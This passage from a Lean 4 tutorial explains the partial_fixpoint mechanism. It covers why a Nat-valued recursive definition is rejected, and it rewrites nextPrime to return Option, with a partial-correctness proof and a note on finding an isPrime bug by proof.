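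The restriction comes from how Lean shows that the equation has a solution. Lean starts with a function that is undefined everywhere and fills in values by repeatedly applying the body. This works only if replacing an undefined value with a real one never changes an answer the body has already given. `Nat` has no spare value to stand for "undefined", so Lean has to use an ordinary number, say 0. For `steps`, the body would turn that 0 into 1. If the recursive call's real value is 5, the answer must change from 1 to 6, so Lean rejects the definition. `Option` avoids this problem because `none` can stand for "undefined", and adding 1 inside `none` gives `none`.

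### Rewriting `nextPrime`

`nextPrime` returns the result of its recursive call unchanged, so Lean accepts it if the programmer deletes `partial` and writes `partial_fixpoint` after the body. Applying the function's defining equation four times then proves `nextPrime 7 = 11`. But proving `n < nextPrime n` still requires a proof that there is a prime above `n`. If `isPrime` rejected every number above `n`, the search would never end, and the equation would be consistent with any value of `nextPrime n`, including 0.

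Returning an `Option` separates the two questions:

```
def nextPrime? (k : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if isPrime (k + 1) then some (k + 1) else nextPrime? (k + 1)
partial_fixpoint

theorem nextPrime?_gt (k r : Nat) :
    nextPrime? k = some r → k < r := by
  apply nextPrime?.partial_correctness (motive := fun k r => k < r)
  intro search ih k r h
  split at h
  · cases h
    exact Nat.lt_succ_self k
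  · exact Nat.lt_of_succ_lt (ih (k + 1) r h)
```

Lean generates the theorem `nextPrime?.partial_correctness`. To use it, one assumes that the recursive calls give right answers whenever they return, and shows that the body does too. Here the body returns either k + 1, which exceeds k, or a number that exceeds k + 1. The proof doesn't rely on there being infinitely many primes.

In the logic, `nextPrime? k` is `none` exactly when the search never ends, although the running program would keep searching instead of returning `none`. Someone who later proves that `isPrime` accepts some number above k can use the equation to show that the result isn't `none`. Together with `nextPrime?_gt`, this proves total correctness for that property without changing the original function. Nobody could prove this for the earlier `primeAbove?`, which combined `partial` with a refined return type, because they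 couldn't rule out `none`.

The equation also makes it possible to find the bug in `isPrime` by proof. Anyone who tries to prove that the result is always prime will get stuck at k = 0, because applying the equation once proves that `nextPrime? 0 = some 1`.
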